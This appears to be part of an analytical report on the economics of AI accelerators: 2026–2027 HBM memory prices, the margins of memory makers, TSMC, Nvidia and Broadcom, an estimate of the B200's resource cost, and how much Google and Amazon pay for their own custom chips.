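TrendForce forecasts HBM4 prices of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, up from $2.05 in 2026, as reported in IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行* (2026). According to Korean media reports covered in The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026), Samsung asked for roughly $4.50 to $5 per gigabit, about three times the $1.50 it was getting for HBM3E. Samsung has not confirmed this asking price, and the final price may differ.

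Sources quote some prices per stack and others per gigabit. The table converts both to prices per gigabyte (eight gigabits), assuming a 12-layer stack holds 36 GB.

| Product and date | Reported price | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix HBM3E, 2025 | about $350 per stack | $10 |
| Samsung HBM3E, October 2026 | $1.50 per gigabit | $12 |
| SK Hynix HBM4, contract for 2026 | about $550 per stack | $15 |
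| HBM4, 2026, TrendForce | $2.05 per gigabit | $16 |
| HBM4, 2027, TrendForce forecast | $3 to $5.50 per gigabit | $24 to $44 |
| Samsung HBM4, reported asking price for 2027 | about $4.50 to $5 per gigabit | $36 to $40 |
| HBM4E, the next version, TrendForce forecast | above $5 per gigabit | above $40 |

Both HBM3E prices are below the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI used for the B200. At $12 per gigabyte, the B200 would cost about $5,700 to build, the bottom of Epoch AI's likely range. Stack size may explain part of the gap. The B200 has eight 24 GB stacks, and smaller stacks cost more per gigabyte because each needs its own base die. TrendForce expects 8-layer stacks to cost 10% to 20% more per gigabit than 12-layer ones in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* (2026).

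A cost breakdown of Nvidia's Rubin Superchip, a board with two accelerators, lists $4,943 of HBM4. Each accelerator has 288 GB, which costs about $4,720 at TrendForce's 2026 price. The $4,943 therefore almost certainly covers only one accelerator, which would make the board's listed total about $4,900 too low. At TrendForce's prices for 2027, 288 GB would cost between $6,900 and $12,700.

聯合新聞網 reports that several chip designers are considering 8-layer memory stacks for 2027, although they cost more per gigabit. Each accelerator would need fewer DRAM dies, so the same memory output would be enough for more accelerators.

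### Memory makers' margins

Micron's gross margin was 86.8% in the quarter to early September 2026, up from 44.7% a year earlier, according to Mynavi News' *Micronの超絶決算が継続中。年間売上高は1年で3.6倍、粗利益率は86.8%まで上昇* (2026). Its customers therefore paid on average 7.6 times what its products cost to make, up from 1.8 times a year earlier.

Higher prices explain nearly all of the change. Micron's quarterly revenue rose from $11.3 billion to $54.2 billion, but the two gross margins imply that its cost of goods sold rose only from about $6.3 billion to $7.2 billion. About $42 billion of the additional $43 billion in revenue was therefore gross profit. Micron expects its gross margin to remain near 86% in the following quarter.

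SK Hynix and Samsung reported operating margins, which are lower than gross margins because they also subtract operating expenses. SK Hynix's was 80% in the third quarter of 2026 (SK Hynix, 2026), up from 47% a year earlier (SK Hynix, 2025). Samsung's chip division reached 72%, according to Hardwareluxx's *KI-Boom lässt Samsungs Umsatz und Gewinn explodieren* (2026), up from about 21%. Samsung does not publish memory profit separately, but memory brings in about 96% of the division's revenue. If the division's other businesses broke even, memory's operating margin was about 75%.

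| Company | Measure | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron (quarter to early September) | Gross margin | 44.7% | 86.8% |
| SK Hynix | Operating margin | 47% | 80% |
| Samsung, all chips | Operating margin | 21% | 72% |

These figures also cover memory for phones, PCs and ordinary servers, and HBM is probably less profitable than average. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports an operating margin of 88% for Micron's phone and PC business and 76% for its Cloud Memory unit, which includes HBM. That fits TrendForce's finding that DDR5 has become a better use of a wafer than HBM.

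Memory makers' margins also vary more than those of other chipmakers. All three companies made operating losses on memory in 2023, when supply exceeded demand, so their 2026 margins are a poor guide to what they earn over a full cycle.

### How long the shortage may last

SK Hynix says demand for its HBM is twice what it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). It told investors that its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports, and it expects the wider memory shortage to continue through 2030. Samsung has contracts for all the HBM it will make in 2027. It expects a tight market until 2028, according to Mediafax's *Samsung avertizează că deficitul de cipuri AI se va agrava* (2026).

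Sellers benefit when customers believe a shortage will last, so these forecasts deserve some caution. Customers' behaviour is better evidence. Epoch AI cites reports that major customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, and even the lithography machines inside them. A customer has little reason to offer this unless additional memory is worth much more to it than the contract price.

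Customers are also accepting longer commitments. Memory makers used to renegotiate contracts every quarter or year. In spring 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix began asking cloud companies to sign for three to five years and GPU designers for three, according to CNews' *Крупные производители микросхем заставляют облачных и GPU-гигантов перейти на долгосрочные контракты* (2026). Some of these contracts set a minimum price that applies even if the market price falls below it. The suppliers also take advance payments, which industry sources expect them to spend on new capacity. SK Hynix now has long-term agreements with 14 large customers, covering more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028.

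Minimum prices in contracts could keep memory margins high after the shortage ends. If a glut arrived in 2028, buyers with those contracts would still pay more than buyers without them, because their minimum prices reflect the 2026 shortage.

New factories will take time. Micron is increasing its construction budget, but most of the increase is for factory space it expects in late 2028 or later, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). Samsung plans to start making HBM at its new P5 plant in 2028.

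### What a doubling of the HBM price does to a B200

The B200 shows how a supplier's price rise affects an accelerator designer. HBM accounts for about $3,600 of its $6,400 unit cost, counting the stacks lost in failed packages. If the price of HBM doubled and nothing else changed, the unit cost would rise to $10,000:

$6,400 + $3,600 = $10,000

At a sale price of $35,000, Nvidia's gross margin on the chip would fall from 82% to 71%, and its gross profit from $28,600 to $25,000.

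Nvidia could also raise its price by $3,600, to $38,600. Buyers would pay about 10% more, and Nvidia would again earn $28,600 per chip. Its gross margin would still be only 74%, because the same profit would be a smaller share of a higher price. To get back to 82%, it would have to charge about $54,700.

Buyers and Nvidia are sharing the added cost. Korea JoongAng Daily reports price rises of more than 15% on Nvidia-based servers shipped from early 2027. Nvidia has warned investors that its margin will fall to 71% or 72%, according to NDTV Profit (2026).

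### TSMC's margin

TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 59.5% a year earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. At that margin, customers paid about three times what their orders cost TSMC to produce. The margin was 67.7% in the second quarter, before TSMC began shipping larger quantities of chips made on its new 2-nanometre process. New processes usually have lower margins at first, while yields are still improving and the machines are new. TSMC expects a margin of 65% to 67% in the fourth quarter.

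Higher prices explain only part of the rise since 2025. TSMC's revenue grew by 41% in US dollars but by 51% in Taiwan dollars, because the Taiwan dollar weakened by about 7%. TSMC charges customers mainly in US dollars and pays many of its costs in Taiwan dollars, so a weaker Taiwan dollar widens its margin. Strong demand also kept its factories full, which spread fixed costs over more wafers.

TSMC negotiates prices privately with each customer and publishes no price list, so outsiders learn of increases mostly from customers, analysts and the trade press. An increase would need to be large to matter much to Nvidia. If TSMC charged 10% more for both wafers and CoWoS, a B200 would cost about $220 more to build, which would lower Nvidia's margin by 0.6 percentage points at a sale price of $35,000.

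### What a wafer costs TSMC

At TSMC's company-wide margin in late 2025, a wafer that sells for $17,000 on 4NP, the B200's process, would cost TSMC about $6,900 to make. At its current margin, the wafer would cost about $5,700.

Roughly half of that is depreciation, the accounting charge for plant and equipment that TSMC has already bought. The rest pays for blank wafers, chemicals, electricity, maintenance and staff. TSMC writes off most of its machines over five years, although many run longer. The 4NP process belongs to a family that entered mass production in 2020, so TSMC has already written off some of the machines that make B200 dies. Its recorded cost for these wafers may therefore be lower than the company average suggests, and its margin on them higher.

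Depreciation is also why TSMC's margin depends so much on demand. An idle machine costs nearly as much as a busy one, so when orders fall, TSMC spreads the same charge over fewer wafers and the cost of each wafer rises.

### Why customers stay, and why TSMC doesn't charge more

A chip designer cannot take a finished design to another foundry, because its circuits are fitted to the rules of one manufacturing process. To move to Samsung or Intel, the designer would have to redo much of the layout, buy or adapt other ready-made circuit blocks, and test the chip again. This can take more than a year, about as long as the time between Nvidia's product generations. For an accelerator, the designer would also have to find a replacement for CoWoS.

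TSMC could probably charge Nvidia more than it does. If it doubled its prices for both dies and packaging, a B200 would cost about $8,600 to build, and Nvidia would still earn a 75% margin at a sale price of $35,000. Micron now charges more than seven times its production cost, while TSMC charges about three times its own. Nvidia's bargaining power as TSMC's largest CoWoS customer may help keep that markup down, but TSMC has also shown restraint. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, has described its pricing as strategic rather than opportunistic.

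TSMC has good commercial reasons to avoid steep price increases. Customers choose a process years before they sell the first chip made on it, and they are more willing to commit to TSMC if they trust it not to raise prices once they have no alternative. Steep increases would also encourage customers to help a competitor improve. According to Hardwareluxx, Samsung is already reporting new orders for its 2-nanometre process, including some from large cloud companies that design their own chips.

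TSMC also has many customers outside AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four US accelerator designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, while phone and PC chips accounted for much of the rest. Few of those chips could absorb a doubling of wafer prices as easily as a B200 could. The same designers used 80% to 85% of CoWoS capacity, so TSMC could raise packaging prices with less harm to other customers.

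This balance may change. Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and Epoch AI expects AI chips to take a growing share of advanced wafers and those wafers to become a more serious bottleneck. Designers who need more wafers would then have to outbid phone makers, and TSMC would have a stronger case for raising its prices.

### The resource cost of a B200

Subtracting the suppliers' margins from the B200's unit cost gives a rough estimate of its resource cost, but the margins and prices have to come from the same period. Epoch AI's HBM price of $15 per gigabyte predates the sharp price increases of 2026. Applying Micron's recent margin of 87% to it would imply that HBM costs only $2 per gigabyte to make, which is almost certainly too low.

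SK Hynix had a company-wide operating margin of 47% in late 2025, and its gross margin was higher. HBM was still more profitable than ordinary memory then, so 50% to 70% is a reasonable estimate of its gross margin. For logic dies, TSMC's company-wide margin is a fair starting point. TSMC does not publish a margin for packaging, but it is probably lower because packaging uses less advanced equipment and more purchased materials. The margin on the remaining parts is a guess.

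| Part of the B200, losses included | Unit cost | Assumed supplier margin | Resource cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $3,600 | 60% (50–70%) | $1,440 |
| Logic dies | $1,100 | 60% (55–70%) | $440 |
| CoWoS packaging | $1,100 | 50% (40–60%) | $550 |
| Other parts, assembly and testing | $600 | 30% (20–40%) | $420 |
| Total | $6,400 | | $2,850 |

The resource cost is about $2,850, or 45% of the unit cost. It would be about $2,200 if every margin were at the high end of its range, and about $3,400 if every margin were at the low end. Including Epoch AI's uncertainty about the unit cost widens the range to roughly $2,000 to $3,900. A sale price of $35,000 is about 12 times the central estimate.

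The ratio of unit cost to resource cost is 2.2 in this estimate. If the price of HBM doubled, the ratio would rise to 3.5, because Nvidia would pay $10,000 for a chip that still took $2,850 of resources to build.

### Depreciation and the equipment makers

Depreciation stays in the resource cost because machines wear out and become obsolete. Making accelerators uses up part of the equipment's useful life, and someone has to build the replacement.

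But suppliers could not sell at resource cost for long. TSMC spent $40.6 billion on plant and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Judging by its revenue and gross margin, it spent about the same amount making everything it sold in that period. If TSMC had charged only its production costs, the depreciation included in its prices would have covered about half of its investment, and it would have had nothing left for research or for the investors who finance new factories.

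Only some of the suppliers' margin therefore pays for future capacity. SK Hynix plans to give its shareholders about 100 trillion won (around $75 billion) for 2026, and at the end of September it still had 98.7 trillion won more in cash than in debt.

The $2,850 still includes the equipment makers' profits, through depreciation on their machines. ASML's gross margin has been a little over 50% in recent years, so its customers pay about twice what its machines cost to build.

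HBM, dies and packaging make up about $2,400 of the B200's resource cost. If half of that is depreciation, and four fifths of the depreciation is for machines rather than buildings, each B200 uses up about $1,000 worth of equipment at purchase prices. As a rough estimate, removing a 50% margin for the equipment makers would lower the B200's total resource cost by nearly $500, to about $2,400. The prices ASML pays specialised suppliers for lasers and mirrors also include margins.

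## Nvidia's margin: its size, its uses and its causes

Nvidia adds far more to the price of an accelerator than its suppliers do. Its gross profit on a $35,000 B200 is $28,600, while the memory makers, TSMC and the other suppliers earn roughly $3,500 between them. Nvidia's accounts show fairly well where its money goes. The reason customers pay so much is harder to establish, because several possible causes grew stronger at the same time.

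### The chip's margin and the company's margin

Nvidia's company-wide margin of 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026 is about five percentage points below Epoch AI's estimate of 80% for the B200 alone. The main reason is probably that boards and racks also contain other firms' parts, on which Nvidia usually earns less.

In Morgan Stanley's price breakdown for a rack of B300s, accelerators make up a little over 60% of the total. If they made up 60% of all Nvidia's revenue at an 80% margin, everything else would need an average margin of 67%:

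0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 67% = 74.8%

On these assumptions, even the other products sell for about three times their cost. Many are Nvidia's own designs, such as network switches and processors. Some resold parts, such as the Rubin rack's memory modules, may also be very profitable.

Nvidia's accounts also include costs that a bill of materials for one chip leaves out. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, in its fiscal 2026 annual report, lists tariffs, shipping, warranties and write-downs of unsold stock among them. The write-downs, net of gains from later selling some of that stock, lowered the margin by 2.6 percentage points in fiscal 2026 and 2.3 points the year before, about half the gap between 80% and 75%.

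The gap could also come partly from the price used in the estimate. Large customers negotiate privately, and Nvidia deducts rebates from its revenue. If the average buyer paid $25,600 for a B200, the chip's margin would be 75% and there would be no gap. There was also a gap in 2024, when SemiAnalysis put the H100's gross margin above 85%, at least ten points higher than Nvidia reported for the whole company in that period.

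### The margin since fiscal 2020

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2026 covers most of calendar 2025. The figures for 2022 onwards come from edgar.tools' *NVIDIA CORP*, a compilation of the company's filings, and the earlier ones from Nvidia's annual reports.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Gross margin | Price-to-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $10.9 billion | 62.0% | 2.6 |
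| 2021 | $16.7 billion | 62.3% | 2.7 |
| 2022 | $26.9 billion | 64.9% | 2.9 |
| 2023 | $27.0 billion | 56.9% | 2.3 |
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | 72.7% | 3.7 |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | 75.0% | 4.0 |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | 71.1% | 3.5 |

The low margin in fiscal 2023 came from unsold chips. During a shortage, Nvidia had ordered large quantities of Ampere chips, the generation before Hopper. Demand then fell short of its forecasts, particularly in China. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2023 Results* attributes the fall in margin to $2.17 billion of inventory charges, mostly for this excess supply. Adding the charges back gives a margin of 65.0%, almost the same as the year before. Some write-downs occur every year, so this figure slightly overstates the underlying margin, but there is little sign that Nvidia had to cut prices deeply across its range.

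In fiscal 2024, Nvidia's revenue more than doubled while its cost of goods sold rose by 43%. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* attributes this mainly to growth in data-centre sales and smaller write-downs, and adds that components were cheaper in the final quarter. Data-centre products earn more per dollar of sales than gaming chips, so the average margin rose as they became a larger part of the business. The increase from 65% to 75% therefore overstates how much the margin rose on any one type of product.

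Nvidia attributes the drop in its margin to 71.1% in fiscal 2026 to the move from eight-accelerator Hopper systems to whole Blackwell racks and to the $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 chips. The move to racks probably mattered more. Without any inventory write-downs or later gains on written-down stock, the margin would have been about 77.3% in fiscal 2025 and 73.7% in fiscal 2026. That decline is almost as large as the reported one because write-downs were also large in fiscal 2025.

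The margin then recovered to 75.0% in the quarter to July 2026, helped by sales of Blackwell Ultra.

### Memory prices and the outlook

Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% in the quarter to January 2027. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer and now also interim chief executive, blamed memory prices when she first gave this forecast in August 2026. According to NDTV Profit, she told analysts that prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and that she expected further increases the following year.

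Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia is absorbing the higher cost on orders it has already accepted. If the margin falls from 74.8% to 71.5%, the cost of goods rises from $25.20 to $28.50 per $100 of sales, an increase of 13%. On the $130 billion of revenue that Nvidia forecasts for the quarter, the lost margin is about $4.3 billion. Some of the decline may come from the switch to Rubin racks, which contain more expensive parts. The margin forecast may also be cautious, since Nvidia predicted 74% for the October quarter and exceeded the top of its range.

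Kress describes the January quarter as the low point for Nvidia's margin and expects a margin of 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028. Nvidia had raised some prices by August 2026, but the increases will affect its results only as it fills newer orders. Nvidia has not disclosed the size of the increases, but Korean press reports put the rise at more than 15% for Nvidia-based servers.

If Nvidia raised its prices by 15% and its costs stayed the same, its margin would go from 71.5% to 75.2%. A forecast of only 72.5% would then imply Nvidia expects its costs to rise by about 11%. In that case, a system that sells for $100 and costs $28.50 would sell for $115 and cost $31.60. Nvidia's gross profit on it would grow from $71.50 to $83.40, so it could earn more per system than in 2026 at a lower percentage margin.

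### What the margin pays for

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026. The goods it sold cost about $29.2 billion. Operating expenses, which include research, sales and administration, were $9.2 billion. Operating profit, which is profit before tax and investment results, was $77.5 billion. Of each dollar of revenue, 25 cents went on the goods, 8 cents went on operating expenses and 67 cents was operating profit.

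Nvidia could have covered the cost of its goods and its operating expenses with $38.4 billion in revenue, a third of the actual figure. Its gross margin would have been 24%. Most of its actual margin is therefore profit, and research costs account for only a small part.

Nvidia's profit is also large compared with its research spending in earlier years, when it spent less and when most of the research behind the chips sold in 2026 took place. It spent $12.9 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025 and $18.5 billion in fiscal 2026. Its operating profit in the quarter to October 2026 alone was about two and a half times those two years' spending combined.

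Another objection is that investors need a reward for risk. Nvidia spent years on AI computing before the market was large, and that work could have failed. The risk may justify high profits after the fact, but Nvidia does not need a 75% margin to keep designing chips, because its prices could fall a long way before it had to cut research.

Nvidia also needs much less of its margin for factories than TSMC or the memory makers do. In fiscal 2026, its operations generated $103 billion of cash, and its capital expenditure was only $6.1 billion. It returned $41 billion to shareholders that year, and another $28.1 billion in the October 2026 quarter.

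### Short supply

A shortage lets a seller raise its price without losing sales. In August 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts that supply limited the company's forecast growth for fiscal 2028 to 70% and that demand would support much more, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia has since raised the forecast to about 75%, partly because it expects to get more manufacturing capacity. This revision is consistent with Huang's claim that supply limits Nvidia's growth, although sellers like to describe their products as scarce.

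Nvidia's past margins suggest that scarcity is only part of the explanation. Nvidia already charged 2.6 to 2.9 times its costs in fiscal 2020 to 2022, before the boom in generative AI. The ratio reached 4.0 in fiscal 2025. The shift from gaming to data centres may have caused some of the increase, but even if scarcity caused all of it, most of the markup would have existed without the AI shortage. The earlier years were not entirely normal, though, because there was a general chip shortage in 2021.

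Scarcity also doesn't explain why Nvidia keeps so much of the money. Its accelerators are scarce because memory, packaging and advanced wafers are, and the suppliers of those could in principle demand most of the profit. Memory makers have begun to do so, while TSMC has been more restrained.

Nvidia may be charging less than the shortage allows. If customers want more accelerators at the current price than Nvidia can ship, it could raise the price and still sell every one. Filling old orders at their original prices costs Nvidia money now but gives customers a reason to order years ahead.

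### Capacity bought in advance

Nvidia reserves suppliers' output long before it needs it. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's supply-related commitments nearly doubled in one quarter, from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion in January 2026, and they have since reached $390 billion. Nvidia recently made agreements with Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Kinsus for substrates and with SPIL for advanced packaging. Kress has also suggested that Nvidia could prepay suppliers that expand faster or offer them other financial help.

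While capacity is fixed, a packaging line or memory stack reserved for Nvidia is unavailable to its competitors. A competitor with a good, lower-priced accelerator may still be unable to deliver enough of them. Over time, Nvidia's commitments may encourage suppliers to build more capacity, some of which competitors could use.

The commitments seem to have increased Nvidia's sales volume more than its percentage margin. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the commitments grew almost eightfold, while the quarterly gross margin rose only from 73.4% to 74.8%. But without them, Nvidia might have paid more for memory in 2026 and had a lower margin.

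Buying ahead is risky because Nvidia cannot cancel some orders. Its manufacturing lead times have at times exceeded twelve months, and chips may lose their market before they arrive, as Ampere and H20 chips did. Part of the margin compensates Nvidia for this risk. The net cost of inventory write-downs was about 2% to 3% of revenue in fiscal 2025 and 2026, far below the operating profit of more than 60% of revenue, but a sudden fall in AI spending could cause much larger losses.

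### CUDA software

CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, includes libraries of ready-made code for common calculations, and developers have built on it for twenty years. A customer that switches to another company's accelerator may have to rewrite parts of its software, retest them and tune them for speed. The rival therefore has to offer a discount large enough to pay for the switch.

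The cost of switching matters less to a customer that buys many accelerators. If adapting a company's software costs $100 million, a buyer of 10,000 accelerators spends $10,000 on each, enough to cancel a large discount, while a buyer of one million spends only $100 on each. CUDA should therefore give Nvidia much more pricing power over small and medium-sized customers than over the largest cloud companies, some of which already design their own accelerators.

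Sales in the October 2026 quarter fit this pattern. Revenue from the largest cloud operators grew by 71% in a year, while revenue from smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises grew by 195%. The difference is only weak evidence of switching costs, because large cloud operators also rent capacity from the smaller AI clouds, and Nvidia helps to finance some of those clouds.

In a letter to shareholders, Nvidia (2026) calls the confidence that CUDA gives customers one of its "deepest moats", or barriers that keep competitors out. Nvidia also argues that compatibility between generations and continuing software improvements keep older systems useful for longer, which would make buyers willing to pay more for new systems.

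CUDA plausibly helps explain why so much of the new demand went to Nvidia when AI spending rose sharply. Its existence alone cannot explain the rise in Nvidia's margin after fiscal 2020, because CUDA was already well over a decade old that year, when the margin was 62%.

### Networking and whole-rack design

Large AI models run on many accelerators, and slow connections between them leave expensive chips idle. Nvidia sells the accelerators, the processors beside them and the switches that connect them, and it designs these parts together. Its networking revenue exceeded $31 billion in fiscal 2026, about 16% of its data-centre revenue. Data-centre networking sales grew by 142% that year, compared with 59% for computing products.

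A competitor therefore has to offer a comparable chip, fast links between dozens of accelerators, software that divides the work among them, and a rack that can power and cool them. A customer who replaces only Nvidia's accelerator may lose the benefit of the rest of the system, which weakens the customer's threat to buy elsewhere.

Nvidia's gross margin fell from 75.0% to 71.1% as it moved to selling complete racks, but its gross profit rose by 57%, from $97.9 billion to $153.5 billion. Selling whole racks appears to lower the average margin while increasing total profit, and may protect the price of the accelerators inside.

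### Pricing by value to the buyer

A company can price its product by cost, adding a percentage to what it paid, or by value, estimating how much better off the customer is with that product than with the next-best one.

Suppose a data-centre operator has power for one more accelerator. A rival's chip costs $10,000 and would earn the operator $50,000 over its life after running costs, for a gain of $40,000. Nvidia's chip would earn $75,000 in its place. The operator would therefore gain the same $40,000 if it paid Nvidia $35,000, regardless of what Nvidia spent on building the chip.

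In its letter to shareholders, Nvidia argues that customers should look at how many tokens, the units in which AI models process text, they can produce and sell per megawatt of power. It cites SemiAnalysis tests in which a rack of Blackwell Ultra accelerators had up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of Hopper systems. The gains were largest in tasks that need quick responses.

Nvidia's behaviour partly fits this account. The company tells investors that short-term changes in its costs generally do not affect its prices, and in 2026 it held prices on existing orders while memory became much more expensive. Its later price increases are consistent with value pricing, since rivals need memory too and will probably have to charge more.

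But Nvidia does not charge for all the additional value. Buyers received a large part of it as more computing for their money. According to Epoch AI, the GB300, the version of Blackwell Ultra in Nvidia's racks, offers about 2.3 times as much peak computing per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. Nvidia may leave buyers this share because it wants them to replace working equipment, or because higher prices would make rival and in-house chips more attractive. On the November 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against such chips, and Kress avoided a direct answer.

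### The H20: a weaker chip at a high price

The H20 shows how far a chip's price can diverge from its manufacturing cost. Nvidia designed it for Chinese customers after the US government limited the speed of accelerators that could be exported to China. It uses the same logic die as the H100, but with much of the computing circuitry disabled, so its peak speed is about 15% of the H100's. It has 96 GB of high-bandwidth memory, compared with 80 GB on the original H100, and probably costs at least as much to build as the H100.

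Epoch AI estimates that the H20 gave buyers 0.31 to 0.32 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. Since the H20 has 15% of the H100's speed, this implies that it sold for a little under half as much, or about $12,000 when an H100 sold for $26,000. If both chips cost around $3,300 to build, as Raymond James estimated for the H100, Nvidia charged nearly eight times the manufacturing cost for the H100 and less than four times for the H20.

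Chinese companies paid about three times as much per unit of peak computing power because they could not legally buy the H100. Their main alternatives were domestic accelerators, such as Huawei's, and smuggled chips. In Epoch AI's data, buyers spent about $18 billion in 2025 dollars on H20s between the start of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

Peak speed makes the H20 look worse than it was for some uses. When a model generates text, the accelerator often spends more time moving data from memory than calculating, and the H20's memory is fast. Its disadvantage was therefore smaller in running models than in training them, and the figure of one third may understate the useful work buyers received per dollar.

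Nvidia (2025) reports that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the export licence requirement of April 2025 and could not ship another $2.5 billion. The chips it then wrote off worked as well as before, and their production cost had not changed. But customers outside China had little reason to buy them, because an H100 offered about three times the performance per dollar.

### Are investments in customers really discounts?

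Nvidia invests part of its profit in companies that buy its products. It invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds in fiscal 2026. Some of the money went to AI developers that buy its accelerators directly or rent them from cloud companies. By July 2026 it had promised a further $25 billion in equity investments, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*.

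Nvidia also supports customers in other ways. It sells hardware to AI clouds under agreements, worth $32 billion in October 2026, that later give it a share of their rental revenue above a guaranteed minimum. Its guarantees for customers' data centres could cost it up to $118 billion if the customers defaulted, including $105 billion for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years.

These arrangements are hidden discounts if Nvidia gets back less than it puts in, and the true price of an accelerator is then lower than reported sales suggest. Suppose Nvidia sells $10 billion of racks to a startup and invests $2 billion in it. If the shares it receives are worth $2 billion, Nvidia has made an ordinary investment and the racks still cost $10 billion. If the shares are worth only $1.2 billion, the other $800 million is in effect an 8% discount, and a 75% gross margin on the racks would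 really be about 73%.

There are good reasons to suspect some discounting. Nvidia could use investments to help customers that cannot afford its prices without offering the same reduction to large cloud companies. A rebate lowers reported revenue and gross margin, but buying a customer's shares does not. Some deals also tie the customer to Nvidia. The Ohio campus will house only Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions, so the guarantee helps secure sales that might otherwise go to a competitor. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia beats Wall Street estimates in first earnings report* notes that critics call the funding of customers circular financing, because the money can return to Nvidia as revenue.

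The opposing view is that Nvidia is acting as an investor and lender. Nvidia says that AI clouds and model makers are growing faster than their finances can support, and it receives shares, future revenue or rights over the leases in exchange for its help. So far its investments have done well on paper. It recorded net gains of $23.7 billion on equity securities in the six months to July 2026, more than it put into private companies and funds in all of the previous fiscal year. But those gains include gains on shares in listed companies, and the value of a private AI company depends partly on investors like Nvidia continuing to fund it. Nvidia warns that the startups may never become profitable.

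The equity investments can account for only a small part of the margin. Under the extreme assumption that all $17.5 billion went to customers in fiscal 2026 and the shares were worthless, Nvidia's effective revenue would have been $198.4 billion instead of $215.9 billion, and its gross margin would have been 68.5% instead of 71.1%.

Guarantees are harder to value because they cost nothing unless a customer fails to pay. They benefit the customer mainly by making borrowing cheaper. If the Ohio guarantee lowered interest costs by one percentage point on the full $105 billion, it would save about $1 billion a year. Nvidia expects each generation of equipment at the site to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, so over five years the saving would equal a discount of about 3%. If AI spending collapsed and OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia could lose far more than that, and its accelerator sales would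 probably be falling at the same time.

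## What accelerators cost companies that design their own

Google and Amazon design some of their own accelerators, so they avoid Nvidia's margin on part of their computing. Google pays about $12,000 for its TPU v7, while Nvidia's B200 sells for $30,000 to $40,000. But both companies pay outside firms to help design the chips and get them made, and also employ their own design teams.

### How Google and Amazon get their chips

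Google decides on the overall architecture of a TPU. Broadcom, a US chip company, turns that architecture into a physical layout, places the orders with TSMC and manages the supply. Google then buys the finished TPUs from Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom earns a gross margin of about 60% on them, with a plausible range of 50% to 65%. At 60%, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 costs Google $2,500. At Nvidia's estimated 80% margin on the B200, the same chip would cost Google $5,000.

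| TPU version | Cost to build | Estimated price to Google |
|---|---|---|
| v4 | $1,100–1,500 | $3,400 |
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,700 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 |

The v7 costs about $5,000 to build, not much less than the B200's $6,400, so most of the difference between Google's $12,000 and the price of a B200 is margin.

The v7's price is the least certain in the table. The Information also reported $12,000 and one analyst estimated $13,000, but a semiconductor research firm put it at $8,000, which would give Broadcom a margin of only about 37% on the chip.

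Amazon does more of the work itself. It bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs, whose engineers design its Trainium accelerators, and it hires Marvell and Alchip for part of the work. SemiAnalysis says Amazon bargains hard and leaves these partners much less profit than Broadcom makes on TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that Amazon pays about $4,000 for each Trainium2.

### The design partners' margins

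Broadcom's adjusted gross margin, which leaves out some accounting charges, was 75% in the quarter to early August 2026, according to *Broadcom Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings* (Pawar, 2026). That is almost the same as Nvidia's, but Broadcom also sells software, which brought in $8.8 billion of its $29.6 billion revenue (Broadcom, 2026). Software costs little to reproduce, and if Broadcom's had a gross margin of 90% to 95%, its chips would average 67% to 69%.

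Custom accelerators probably earn less than that average. In 2025 Broadcom repeatedly told investors that margins on custom accelerators were below its overall margin, and the investment bank UBS estimated them at 55%. When an analyst suggested in early 2026 that the margin had fallen to between 45% and 50%, chief executive Hock Tan firmly disagreed, saying it would be fairly consistent with the rest of Broadcom's chip business.

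Memory is also lowering Broadcom's margin. AktienCheck's *Broadcom Aktie* (2026) reports that Broadcom expects a margin of about 73% for the quarter to November 2026, down from 78% a year earlier, because its custom chips contain more memory. According to MarketBeat, Broadcom's finance chief had attributed an earlier decline to chip sales growing faster than software sales, and said that chip margins had not changed structurally. Both causes can lower the margin at once. If Broadcom charges a smaller markup on memory than on the rest of a TPU, Epoch AI's 60% could be too high for the v7, and the v7's price would be closer to the $8,000 estimate.

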